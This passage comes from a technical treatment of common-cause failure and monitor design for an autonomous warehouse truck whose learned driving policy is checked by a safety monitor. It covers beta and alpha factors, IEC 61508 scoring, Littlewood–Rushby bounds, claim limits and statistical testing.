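| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 4 | 10⁻¹² | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

A second monitor reduces the probability by a factor of 20, a third reduces it by another 2%, and a fourth makes no visible difference, because the probability cannot fall below βq.

In the formula, the common-cause term is proportional to q, so more reliable monitors lower this floor. A draft of IEC 61508, part 6 (International Electrotechnical Commission, 1997) calls the justification for this proportionality tenuous but says the proportionality holds in practice. One explanation is that equipment that fails more often needs more repairs, and each repair gives technicians another chance to make the same mistake on both channels.

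Some improvements do not lower the floor. Suppose a longer-lasting laser halves each monitor's q to 5 × 10⁻⁴ but leaves the common causes as they were. The probability that two monitors fail together then falls only from 5.09 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.02 × 10⁻⁵. Their β doubles to 0.1, because the same common causes now account for twice the share of each monitor's failures.

### Groups of three or more

For three channels, the beta-factor model assumes that either one channel fails alone or all three fail together, but a common cause may disable only two. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that risk assessments for nuclear power plants mostly use one of two models that allow for this.

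The alpha-factor model sorts failure events by the number of components involved. If nₖ is the number of events in which exactly k of the m components in a group failed, then:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

The multiple-Greek-letter model uses a chain of conditional probabilities. β is the probability that the cause of one component's failure also disabled at least one other component. γ is the probability that the cause disabled at least two others, given that it disabled at least one. Further letters extend the chain to larger groups.

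Suppose the records for groups of three show 100 failure events, of which 96 involved one component, 3 involved two and 1 involved all three. The alpha factors are 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01. These events include 105 component failures, 9 of which had a shared cause, so β is 9/105, or 8.6%. Three of those nine came from the triple failure, so γ is 1/3. The simple beta-factor model would assign all nine to triple failures, which would make losing all three components look three times as likely as it was.

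An alpha factor can't be compared directly with a beta factor, because alpha is a fraction of failure events and beta is a fraction of component failures. In a group of two components, an α₂ of 1% corresponds to a β of about 2%. The calculation for the truck needs only β, because the truck has only two channels, the policy and the monitor.

### Scoring β with a checklist

Engineers without failure records can estimate β from a checklist in part 6 of IEC 61508. The draft version has about 40 questions, and each favourable answer earns points. For sensors, routing the channels' signal cables separately earns 3 points, training maintenance staff to understand common-cause failures earns 5, and measuring by different physical principles earns 7.5. Testing the system against heat, vibration and other environmental influences earns 20. The total determines β:

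| Score | β for logic | β for sensors or actuators |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 120 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 70 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

Hauge and colleagues give the same overall ranges for the 2010 edition. They object that engineers usually have to improve several answers before β changes, so better separation between channels may not lower it. A small difference in score can also change β too much. In the draft's worked examples, a pair of logic channels built with different technologies scores 59 and a pair built with the same technology scores 44.5. The table gives the first pair a β of 2% and the second a β of 5%, but another half a point would have put the second pair in the 2% band too.

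The draft allows a lower β if the channels test themselves frequently, because a common cause may not disable both at once. When a shared cooling fan fails, for example, one channel may overheat tens of minutes before the other, which leaves time for a self-test to detect the first failure and shut the machine down. A shared blind spot leaves no such delay, because if neither the policy nor the monitor can recognise a crouching person, both fail as soon as the truck meets one.

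IEC set the checklist's scores by engineering judgement because it knew of no data for calibrating them. The checklist builds on a method that Humphreys published in 1987, which also weighted its factors by expert judgement and could produce a β from 0.01% to 30%.

### Estimating β from operating records

Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations. They looked for dangerous failures that stayed hidden until a test or a real demand, and then for groups of similar components that had failed from the same cause. They recommend a β of 11% for pressure safety valves, 12% for shutdown valves, 15% for detectors and transmitters, and 20% for fire dampers. A 2013 industry handbook had given values of 5–7%. All the new values are above the 10% maximum in the IEC checklist.

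These estimates are uncertain. The review found 54 hidden failures of level transmitters, 13 of which occurred in three common-cause events that disabled nine, two and two transmitters. Three ways of calculating β from these counts give 24%, 13% and 18%. The records did not show which transmitters backed each other up, so Hauge and colleagues had to assume a group size for the third method, the one they relied on most. For shutdown valves, β ranged from 5% to 40% between installations, so an average is a poor guide to any one site.

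Ma and colleagues report lower values from nuclear power plants in the United States. For failures to start in a group of two motor-driven pumps, α₂ is 1.07%, which corresponds to a β of about 2%. The value depends on the cause, with α₂ at 1.5% for failures due to design and 3.5% for those due to the environment. Common-cause events at these plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020, which leaves fewer events for estimating the parameters.

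β values from 1% to 20% therefore have some support for hardware, depending on the equipment and the site. The truck's β of 0.05 is within this range, but no measurement of a learned controller supports it.

### The truck's corrected budget

The policy and the monitor are not identical channels, so the analyst has to specify whose failures β refers to. Here it is the fraction of the policy's unsafe commands whose cause also blinds the monitor. All of these commands get through. Of the remaining 1 − β, the monitor lets through the same fraction as before:

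unstopped fraction = β + (1 − β)[1 − k(1 − q)]

The permissible λ is the budget B divided by this fraction. The table uses the truck's existing figures (B = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, k = 0.99, q = 10⁻³). The last column compares the result with the λ permitted without a monitor.

| β | Unstopped fraction | Permissible λ per hour | Growth in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.011 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 91 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 48 |
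| 0.02 | 0.031 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 32 |
| 0.05 | 0.060 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 17 |
| 0.10 | 0.110 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 |
| 0.20 | 0.209 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 |

With a β of 0.05, the policy may issue only one unsafe command per 1.2 million hours, instead of one per 220,000. Across the fleet of 1,000 trucks, that is about four a year instead of 23.

Common causes now use 83% of the budget for unstopped commands. Even a monitor that never broke down and caught every unsafe command not due to a common cause could raise the permissible λ to at most 1/β, or 20, times its value without a monitor. Replacing the truck's monitor with this one would increase the permissible λ by only 21%, to 10⁻⁶.

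Improving the policy may also help less than expected. Suppose retraining halves the unsafe commands that the monitor can recognise but leaves the shared causes unchanged. λ falls from 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.3 × 10⁻⁷, but the rate of unstopped commands falls by only 9%, because β has risen to 9.5%. With the old β, engineers would expect that rate to fall by almost half. Engineers therefore need to re-estimate β after every retraining.

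### Counting each miss once

The corrected formula changes the meaning of k. It used to be the monitor's coverage of all the policy's unsafe commands. Now it is measured without the commands whose cause also prevents the monitor from detecting them, because β already accounts for those.

Suppose the policy issues 10,000 unsafe commands in a simulation and 500 of them have a shared cause. A working monitor misses all 500 and another 95 of the remaining 9,500. In the corrected formula, k is the share of those 9,500 that the monitor catches, or 0.99. Its coverage of all 10,000 commands is 0.9405. Either k = 0.99 with β = 0.05 or k = 0.9405 with β = 0 gives the correct λ of 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. Combining k = 0.9405 with β = 0.05 counts the 500 misses twice and gives 4.7 × 10⁻⁷, which is safe but makes the policy's target almost twice as strict as necessary.

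The opposite error is dangerous. Suppose the engineers measure a k of 0.99 on the recordings that both channels' developers used for training. If nobody crouches in those recordings, the test cannot reveal that both channels miss crouching people. If the engineers then set β to zero because they have measured coverage, they will permit a λ of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶. With a true β of 0.05, unstopped commands would cause 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, almost three times the risk target for the whole truck.

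The same rule applies to situations that are hard for both channels. If the engineers measure the monitor's coverage at the aisle ends where the policy fails, k already includes the effect of that difficulty, so they should not also add it to β.

### Do hardware values apply to a learned policy?

A serious objection to the truck's β is that the published values come from valves, pumps, transmitters and judgements about electronics, so they provide no evidence about two networks trained on the same recordings. IEC's 1997 draft restricts its method to hardware, calls modelling software failures impracticable, and warns against using the result as a failure rate that includes software. The later edition, IEC (2010), also describes the method as one for hardware-related common-cause failures.

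The truck could earn points for separate cables, separate circuit boards and well-trained technicians even if neither channel's training data contained a crouching person. Software can also have a β far above the checklist's maximum. Many pairs of programs in the coding-agent experiment failed on exactly the same tests, which amounts to a β of 1.

The objection is weaker for values from operating records, which include mistakes in design and specification. Hauge and colleagues attribute 45% of the common-cause problems with shutdown valves to design, 35% to operation, maintenance and modifications, and 20% to the environment. In one case, 11 valves failed together because they were a type that fails open, in an application that needed them to fail closed. This resembles the truck's problem of two channels sharing a wrong specification. But the valve data are evidence only that such mistakes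 also occur in hardware, not that they occur in the same proportion in learned components.

Engineers can choose a β that the true value is unlikely to exceed. With a β of 0.2, the truck's permissible λ is 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, still almost five times as high as without a monitor. This upper limit needs justification. A limit of 0.2 might be reasonable for a learned policy and a geometric monitor with separate sensors. For two networks trained on the same recordings and labels, any value below 1 would be hard to defend without further evidence, and with a value of 1 the permissible λ is no higher than without a monitor.

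### Testing the assumption

Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend varying the common-cause probability to see how strongly the top event depends on it, and analysing it in more detail if the effect is large. For the truck, raising β from 0.05 to 0.06 lowers the permissible λ by 14%, while making the monitor break down ten times as often lowers it by only 12%. The engineers should therefore put more effort into finding shared causes than into refining their estimate of q.

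They can also check how far β could rise before the truck exceeded its risk target. If they set λ at 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ and β turned out to be 0.087, unstopped commands would use up their own budget and the whole reserve of 3 × 10⁻⁸. A β of 0.15, the value Hauge and colleagues suggest for detectors, would bring the truck's total to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, or 50% above T. A checklist can't provide enough evidence for a design that depends on β being below 0.087.

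### Removing the shared cause

The engineers can also change the design so β matters less. Hauge and colleagues distinguish a root cause, which makes a component fail, from a coupling factor, which exposes several components to the same cause. If sand is wearing out two valves in the same pipe, for example, a filter removes the root cause. Moving pressure sensors to separate stretches of pipe removes a coupling factor between them.

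On the truck, the root cause might be a lack of crouching people in the recordings, and the coupling factor might be that both channels learned from those recordings. Adding crouching people to the training data could improve both channels and would lower λ. Replacing the learned monitor with one that calculates distances from laser measurements would remove the coupling but leave the policy's mistake in place. If the missing examples account for 0.03 of the truck's β of 0.05, either change could reduce β to about 0.02. Replacing the monitor would nearly double the permissible λ, to 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, provided the new monitor had the same k and q. The IEC draft gives only 3 points for finding common causes through a fault tree or similar analysis and designing them out, far less than this change could be worth on the truck.

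Shared causes that remain can have their own events in the tree. Ma and colleagues recommend this for digital control systems in nuclear plants, where one failure can affect several components or systems. They would model those dependencies explicitly instead of using the statistical methods developed for hardware. For the truck, one such event would be a crouching person whom neither channel recognises, with a rate based on how often people crouch in that warehouse. If staff started picking goods from floor level, the engineers could update that rate directly, but they would not know how to adjust a general β of 0.05.

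Design changes can create new problems. Hauge and colleagues note that when a plant uses many different types of device, technicians become less familiar with each one, which can lead to more human error. A change may also fail to remove the cause. At one installation, workers fitted weather protection to valves that had failed from corrosion, but the failures returned. If the truck's engineers replace the shared bracket, they should keep the old bracket's contribution in β until tests show that a knock no longer displaces both sensors.

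## Monitors simple enough to be free of faults

No published data support a value of β for a learned policy and its monitor. Littlewood and Rushby show how to bound the probability that two channels fail together without estimating how much their failures overlap. Their method works only if one channel is so simple that it may contain no faults.

### The reactor that prompted the idea

The argument grew out of one author's work in the early 1990s on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The reactor has two protection systems, and either can shut it down. The primary system's software has about 100,000 lines of code, partly because it also tests the system's hardware. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so the system was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less and needs no software. Its designers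 might have been able to claim that it had no design faults. A regulator would be unlikely to accept that claim as certain, but might accept a probability that it was true.

In the general version, channel A is complex and fails on a random demand with probability pA. Channel B is simple and is imperfect with probability pB. A channel is perfect if its design would never let the harmful event happen, however long it ran. It may still break lesser requirements, for example by logging the wrong time. Hardware breakdowns need a separate calculation.

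### Why these two probabilities can be multiplied

The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. If B is perfect, this can't happen. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. Therefore:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = pA × pB

The last step is valid only if the two events are independent. The failures of two complex channels are not independent, because the policy and the monitor are both more likely to fail at hard aisle ends.

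Whether the monitor contains a fault was fixed when its developers finished it and doesn't vary between aisle ends. A policy failure is therefore evidence about the aisle end where it happened, but not about whether the monitor contains a fault. If one in 100 monitors developed this way contains a fault, the probability that this one does is still one in 100 after the policy has failed.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, explain this with two urns. One holds every demand the system could face, with black balls for the demands on which A fails. The other holds every program that B's developers might have written, with black balls for the imperfect ones. Draws from the two urns are independent. For two fallible channels, however, the calculation depends on whether program B fails on the demand drawn from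 the first urn, so it must include the covariance of difficulty.

The bound is pessimistic, since a faulty monitor would usually still catch some of the policy's mistakes. The bound can still be useful. In the earlier example of hard aisle ends, two fallible channels each failed at one aisle end in 1,000 and failed together at one in 10,000. If the monitor instead had a one in 100 chance of being imperfect, the bound on joint failure would be one in 100,000.

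### What the assessor doesn't know

So far pA and pB describe chance in the world, or aleatory uncertainty. Someone who knew both values exactly still couldn't predict whether A would fail on the next demand. In practice, a safety assessor doesn't know the values, and this epistemic uncertainty can reintroduce dependence. If A fails a test, the assessor may suspect that the developers misunderstood the requirements, which would make a fault in B more likely too.

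For example, suppose an assessor is 99% sure that both teams understood the requirements, in which case pA is 10⁻⁴ and pB is 10⁻². If they misunderstood, both channels are useless and both values are 1. The assessor's averages are then about 0.01 for pA and 0.02 for pB. Multiplying them gives 2 × 10⁻⁴, but the system's failure probability could be 0.01, because there is a 1% chance that neither channel works.

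Littlewood and Rushby therefore put all such shared doubts into a separate probability, C, and assume that the system always fails if they turn out to be justified:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

PA and PB are the assessor's average estimates of pA and pB, leaving aside the doubts in C. When C is small, the bound is almost exactly C + PA × PB.

With C = 10⁻⁵, PA = 10⁻⁴ and PB = 10⁻², the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, and C accounts for 91% of it. Making B ten times less likely to be imperfect would lower the bound only to 1.01 × 10⁻⁵. Littlewood and Rushby think 10⁻⁴ is about the lowest PA that realistic testing can support. Their example uses a PA of 10⁻³, which gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻⁵.

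They argue that shared causes are the only sound reason for an assessor to link beliefs about the two channels. Some cases may be harder to prove than others, but a machine-checked proof covers the hard cases as securely as the easy ones. This argument is convincing when the claim of perfection rests on a proof, but weaker when it rests mostly on tests, because tests can miss the same rare situations in which A fails.

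### Claim limits

British assessors often reject claims of a failure probability below a fixed value, called a claim limit. Littlewood and Rushby reported in 2012 that the usual limit for a whole system was around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and that guidance for civil nuclear plants recommended 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. They interpreted these limits as a judgement that there is always some doubt about a system's requirements.

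Their formula also holds only if C is large enough to account for every link between the assessor's beliefs about A and B. An assessor who reduced C to 10⁻⁹ could no longer treat the remaining beliefs as independent.

Some claimed failure probabilities are far below these limits. Zhao and colleagues cite one of 10⁻⁹ for the combined control and instrumentation safety systems of the UK version of the European Pressurised Reactor. A C of 10⁻⁵ would by itself be 10,000 times that figure. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that such a gap could mean either that people should distrust claims of extreme reliability or that putting every shared doubt into C is too crude for systems that need such reliability.

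Claim limits suit machines that face few demands. If a reactor's protection system faces two demands a year, a C of 10⁻⁵ means one failure from shared causes in 50,000 years. But someone steps out dangerously close to the truck about once every 100 hours. If an assessor insisted on the same C for each encounter, shared causes alone would account for 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour, which is the truck's whole risk target. The engineers would have to make the encounters rarer, perhaps with barriers at the aisle ends, or produce enough evidence for a lower C.

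### What could be wrong with a proved monitor

The evidence for a small PB usually includes a formal specification, which states mathematically what the monitor must do, and a proof that the program meets it. In an earlier version of their paper, Littlewood and Rushby list the ways this can go wrong. The requirements may be wrong, which they count in C, or the specification may express the right requirements incorrectly. The program in the proof may differ from the code that runs on the machine, or the proof software may have a fault.

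If PB is to be 10⁻³, they would allow about 10⁻⁴ for faulty proof software and divide most of the rest between errors in the specification and gaps in the proof. They consider specification errors the greatest danger. When researchers used software to analyse a number of specifications that people had checked only by hand, they found flaws in most of them.

Tests are still necessary because they can expose false assumptions behind a proof. A single failure in the final tests shows that the channel is not perfect, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace all of it.

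The 2012 paper suggests values of PB from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ but notes that nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* uses the operating records of earlier, similar systems as evidence. A company that had sold many simple scanner monitors could use this approach if its new monitor was similar to the old ones.

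### From demands to continuous control

For a channel measured by its failures per hour, as the policy is, Littlewood and Rushby adapt the bound to a complex operational channel with a simple monitor:

rate of harm ≤ M₁ + FA × PB₁

FA is the operational channel's failure rate, which for the truck is λ. PB₁ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a danger. M₁ is the rate of harm from failures in anything the two channels share, such as a sensor, and FA excludes those failures. They regard a PB₁ of 10⁻³ as modest and plausible.

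With a β of 0.05 and a λ of 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, shared causes on the truck produce about 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour. Suppose the engineers halve this to roughly 2 × 10⁻⁸ by separating the sensors and the training data. That leaves 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the budget for unstopped commands. The monitor's breakdown probability of 10⁻³ has to be added to PB₁, because the formula ignores hardware. The permissible λ is then:

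3 × 10⁻⁸ / (10⁻³ + 10⁻³) = 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

This is 18 times the figure for a β of 0.05 and 300 times the figure without a monitor. It also depends on a fault-free monitor stopping every unsafe command outside the shared causes, which is hard to achieve.

A monitor can also intervene when nothing is wrong. With two protection channels, either can shut a reactor down needlessly. In the monitored design only the monitor can do so, and the corresponding bound is:

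rate of unwanted interventions ≤ M₂ + FB₂ × PB₂

Here PB₂ is the probability that the monitor has a fault that could cause false alarms, FB₂ is how often it would raise them if it had one, and M₂ is the rate due to shared parts. Multiplying each bound by the cost of the event, c₁ or c₂, gives the total risk per hour:

risk ≤ c₁(M₁ + FA × PB₁) + c₂(M₂ + FB₂ × PB₂)

If an unwanted intervention is dangerous, PB₂ may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. Tests showing that FB₂ is about 10⁻³ could relax this requirement to a value similar to PB₁. The truck loses only a couple of minutes when it stops needlessly, so the first half of the formula matters much more.

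### Choosing what to monitor

Littlewood and Rushby describe two incidents in which the problem was what the monitor checked. In one, in February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one in charge couldn't send commands to the pumps. A separate device checked for low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

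In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were struggling to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank for a while. The aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. As its designers had specified, a monitor treated that rate as implausible and as a sign that a data connection had failed, and the automatic reset that followed blanked the displays.

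Proving the monitor's software correct would have prevented neither incident. How well a property matches the real danger varies from one situation to the next, so Littlewood and Rushby treat it as a matter of reliability and keep it out of PB. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a summary for engineers, says more bluntly that the system needs a perfect way to tell whether channel A is healthy.

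For the truck, the match between property and danger is part of the coverage, k. If there are no shared causes, the fraction of unsafe commands that gets through is at most:

(1 − k) + k(PB₁ + q)

Even a monitor free of faults therefore can't exceed the ceiling that its coverage sets on the growth of λ.

### Multiplying claims and adding doubts

With C, an assessor can treat the remaining beliefs about the two channels as independent, but only by assuming that C accounts for every link between them. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) avoids this assumption. Suppose an assessor is 95% confident that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 95% confident that pB is below 10⁻². Whatever the link between these beliefs, the chance that at least one bound is wrong is at most 5% + 5% = 10%, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system's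 failure probability is below the product of the bounds, 10⁻⁷.

This is less helpful for a risk target, which limits an average rate. The same beliefs allow an average failure probability of about 0.05, because both channels might be useless in the 5% of cases that the assessor doubts. The bound is much lower if the assessor can rule out the worst cases. If pA is certainly below 10⁻³ and pB certainly below 10⁻¹, the paper's formula gives an average of at most 5 × 10⁻⁶ (the paper prints 10⁻⁵, apparently because of an arithmetic error).

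Littlewood and Povyakalo also warn that an average failure probability doesn't give the chance of getting through many demands without a failure. This matters here because all 1,000 trucks would carry the same monitor. With a λ of 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, the fleet would issue 75 unsafe commands a year. If PB₁ is 10⁻³, there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that design faults in the monitor cause no collisions, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that they cause up to 75 a year. The average is at most 0.075 a year, which fits the budget, but a warehouse owner might still prefer to start with ten trucks to limit the number of collisions if the monitor is faulty.

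### Almost perfect channels

Failure-free tests do surprisingly little to raise confidence in perfection. A channel that has passed 100,000 tests may be perfect, or it may fail once in a billion demands, and the tests can't distinguish between the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with quasi-perfection, which means having a failure probability no higher than some very small number ε. If pB is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes:

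P(both fail) ≤ ε(1 − pB) + pA × pB

In one illustrative case, ε is 10⁻⁶ and the assessor starts with a strong belief that B is perfect. The upper limit on the probability that B is imperfect is 2.8% after 100,000 failure-free demands and still 2.8% after ten million. Over the same range, the limit on the probability that B is not quasi-perfect falls from 2.5% to about one in a million. The limit on the system's failure probability improves less, from 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ under the older method to 10⁻⁶, because it can't fall below ε.

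The formula doesn't multiply ε by pA, since a quasi-perfect channel might fail on exactly the demands on which A fails. For the truck, with one dangerous encounter every 100 hours, ε would therefore have to be below 5 × 10⁻⁶ to stay within the budget for unstopped commands. Zhao and colleagues find that the method seems to help once the number of failure-free demands exceeds 1/ε, which here is 200,000. The fleet would take four years to encounter that many demands.

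A reviewer of the paper by Zhao and colleagues doubted that assessors who might face legal consequences would be any more willing to state a few probabilities than a complete distribution. The researchers accepted that the task remains difficult, but replied that an assessor who can't state even a few probabilities should not make a claim.

### Three monitors for the truck

A learned policy can be channel A, because the argument requires nothing of A except a failure rate. The monitor has to check a property that engineers can specify and verify.

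A speed limiter passes this test easily. It compares the wheel speed with a fixed limit and cuts the power above it. If the limit were 0.3 metres per second, assumed here to be too slow to injure anyone, the limiter would prevent the harmful event whatever the policy did. But the truck would need 200 seconds to travel a 60-metre aisle, instead of 30 seconds at 2 metres per second.

The engineers could apply the limit only for the last three metres before each aisle end. At ten aisle ends an hour, the truck would lose about 85 seconds an hour, or 2.4% of its time. The limiter should default to the low speed and allow a higher one only for a set distance after the truck passes a floor marker, so that a missing marker would only slow the truck down. The limiter would also need its own wheel-speed sensor, because a fault in a shared one would count in M₁. If 80% of the policy's unsafe commands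 occurred at aisle ends, a perfect limiter could raise the permissible λ at most fivefold.

The truck's scanner-based monitor is a harder case. Engineers could specify its program, which has to check whether any laser reflection lies within the truck's stopping distance, and prove it correct. But the monitor's coverage would still be 0.99, because it would miss people whom the laser doesn't reach in time. With a PB₁ of 10⁻³ and no shared causes, λ could therefore be at most 4.2 × 10⁻⁶.

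A stricter property would help. The monitor could require that the truck can always stop within the distance the scanner shows to be clear, and count any space behind an obstacle as occupied. Suppose the truck takes a quarter of a second to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It then needs 1.5 metres of clear floor to travel at 2 metres per second, and has to slow to 1 metre per second where a pallet leaves only half a metre in view. The monitor doesn't need to recognise the person behind the pallet, because it already counts that space as occupied. The specification would also have to allow for people walking towards the truck, and the scanner could still miss someone lying below its beam.

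A monitor that uses a neural network to recognise people fails the test. Nobody can completely specify what a person looks like in a camera image, so the developers cannot prove the network correct and would have to assume that it has faults. PB₁ is then 1, and the bound on the rate of harm is no lower than λ. The network may well prevent many collisions, but its developers have to show this by measuring its coverage and justifying a value of β.

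Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, analyse pairs of fallible channels like this one, starting from the assessor's confidence that the dependence between the channels is "not worse than independence". If the truck's engineers were 95% confident of that, they would have to allow for a 5% chance that the monitor misses every unsafe command. This would reduce the permissible λ as much as a β of 0.05 would.

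Some machines can't avoid a monitor that uses machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommend treating learned components as untrusted black boxes and checking them from outside. They concede that the checker may itself need AI, because perception is difficult without it, and ask for a checker that differs from the component it checks. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a compromise in which the monitor's sensor uses machine learning but the guards, which decide whether the machine is leaving its safe limits, do not. Engineers can then verify the guards, although a guard will still make the wrong decision if the sensor reports that an occupied aisle is empty.

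### The step between the sensor and the monitor

Even a conventional sensor needs software to clean up its readings. One example, a spike filter with no diverse backup, led to the 2008 A330 accident near Learmonth. Littlewood and Rushby treat such software as a possible single point of failure in otherwise diverse designs.

The truck's scanner might have a similar filter that discards brief, isolated reflections as dust. The filter could also discard the reflection from a person's leg that is visible only briefly between two pallets. If the policy and the monitor both receive the filtered data, neither can detect the person, and the collision counts in M₁ even if the engineers proved the monitor correct.

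Giving the monitor its own filter would remove the shared cause, but the filter would then be part of channel B and would have to be free of faults too. Engineers can verify that the filter never discards a reflection that appears in three consecutive scans, but they can't verify a rule such as "remove dust and keep people". At 25 scans a second, waiting for the third scan takes 0.08 seconds, so the monitor would have to add 16 centimetres to the stopping distance at full speed. It would also stop the truck for any dust that lingered that long.

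## Testing the channels separately

A permissible λ is useful only if engineers can show that the policy's failure rate stays below it. No handbook lists this rate for a newly trained policy, so the main evidence is a long record of operation without an unsafe command.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the probability that it passes all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. When np is 3, this probability is about 5%. After n trials without a failure, engineers can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n, because a system with a higher p would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. Similarly, showing with the same confidence that a failure rate is below R per hour takes about 3/R hours without a failure.

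If a system fails with probability p in each trial, 1/p trials are too few to test it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) prove in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that when p is below 0.1, the system has at least a 13% chance of passing that test. For very small p, the chance is about 37%.

The table applies the rule to the truck, at 5,000 working hours a year.

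| What the test has to show | Limit per hour | Failure-free hours | 1,000 trucks | 100 trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions of all kinds | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 6 years | 60 years |
| Unstopped unsafe commands | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 6 × 10⁷ | 12 years | 120 years |
| Policy's unsafe commands, β = 0.05 | 8.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁶ | 9 months | 7 years |
| Policy's unsafe commands, β = 0 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.7 × 10⁵ | 7 weeks | 16 months |

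Testing the whole truck against its target would take most of the truck's working life, even with the full fleet. The monitor increases the policy's share of the risk target, which shortens the policy's test by the same factor. With a β of 0.05, testing the policy would take a seventeenth of the hours it would take without a monitor.

The policy has to be much safer than its share of the risk target requires to have a good chance of passing. A policy that only just meets its share has a 5% chance of finishing the test without an unsafe command, while one with a tenth of that rate of unsafe commands has a 74% chance. If the policy issues one unsafe command and the engineers leave it unchanged, the test has to be 58% longer to support the same claim. If they retrain it to remove the mistake, they have a new policy with no test record. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same objection to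 road testing, where changing one line of planning code could mean starting again.

The trucks can run with their monitors on during the test, because an unsafe command counts against the policy even if the monitor stops it. However, someone has to decide which stops were necessary. At one needless stop every 100 hours, a test of 3.6 million hours would produce 36,000 needless stops, compared with about three unsafe commands from a policy that just meets its share. Misjudging the stops for those three commands as needless would turn a failed test into a pass.

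Simulation could supply the hours more cheaply, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the policy. A simulator that correctly predicts one policy's accident rate may mispredict the next policy's. In their example, a new policy has a 10⁻⁸ probability of making an odd manoeuvre that confuses human drivers and leads to a crash. The old policy never made this manoeuvre, so comparing simulated with real driving under that policy would not have shown that the simulator lacked the drivers' reaction.

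### Mobileye's argument

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, set a target for self-driving cars of 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per hour, a thousandth of the rate they give for human drivers in the United States. They estimate that collecting 10⁹ hours of driving would require recording 3.3 million cars for a year. By the rule of three, demonstrating that a car meets the target would take three times as many cars.

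Mobileye first separates sensing from planning. Engineers can test a sensing system on recordings because the car's actions have little effect on which scenes it meets. A planner changes what other drivers do next, so recordings can't test it. Mobileye wants the planner to follow formal rules, such as a minimum following distance, which should prevent it from causing an accident as long as its picture of the road is correct. The statistical argument covers only sensing. Engineers could test the truck's monitor on recordings in the same way, but they have no proof that its learned policy would avoid causing accidents, even with a correct picture of the road.

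Electronic Design's *Formula Accounts for Fault in Self-Driving Vehicle Accidents* describes a car with three sensing subsystems: a camera system, a high-definition map, and a combination of radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light). Each subsystem decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the car follows the majority. A subsystem can miss a real danger or report one that doesn't exist. False reports matter too, because a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind.

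Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do not require the errors to be fully independent. They assume that for any two subsystems:

P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs)

If the errors are independent, c = 1 is enough. Suppose each subsystem misses a danger with probability at most p and raises a false alarm with probability at most p. The vote misses a danger only if at least two subsystems miss it. There are three pairs of subsystems, and each pair errs together with probability at most cp², so the vote misses a danger with probability at most 3cp². The same calculation applies to false alarms, which gives:

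P(dangerous miss or false alarm) ≤ 6cp²

The bound depends on the square of p, which reduces the testing needed. If p is 10⁻⁵ and c is 1, the bound is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which meets the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that testing each subsystem on about 10⁵ examples can replace testing the whole system on 10⁹.

### Checking the numbers

At a p of 10⁻⁵, the bound stays below 10⁻⁹ only if c is below about 1.7. But by the rule of three, 10⁵ examples without an error show only that p is below 3 × 10⁻⁵. At that limit, the bound is 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ even if c is 1, the most favourable assumption, so the test as described would miss the target by a factor of about five.

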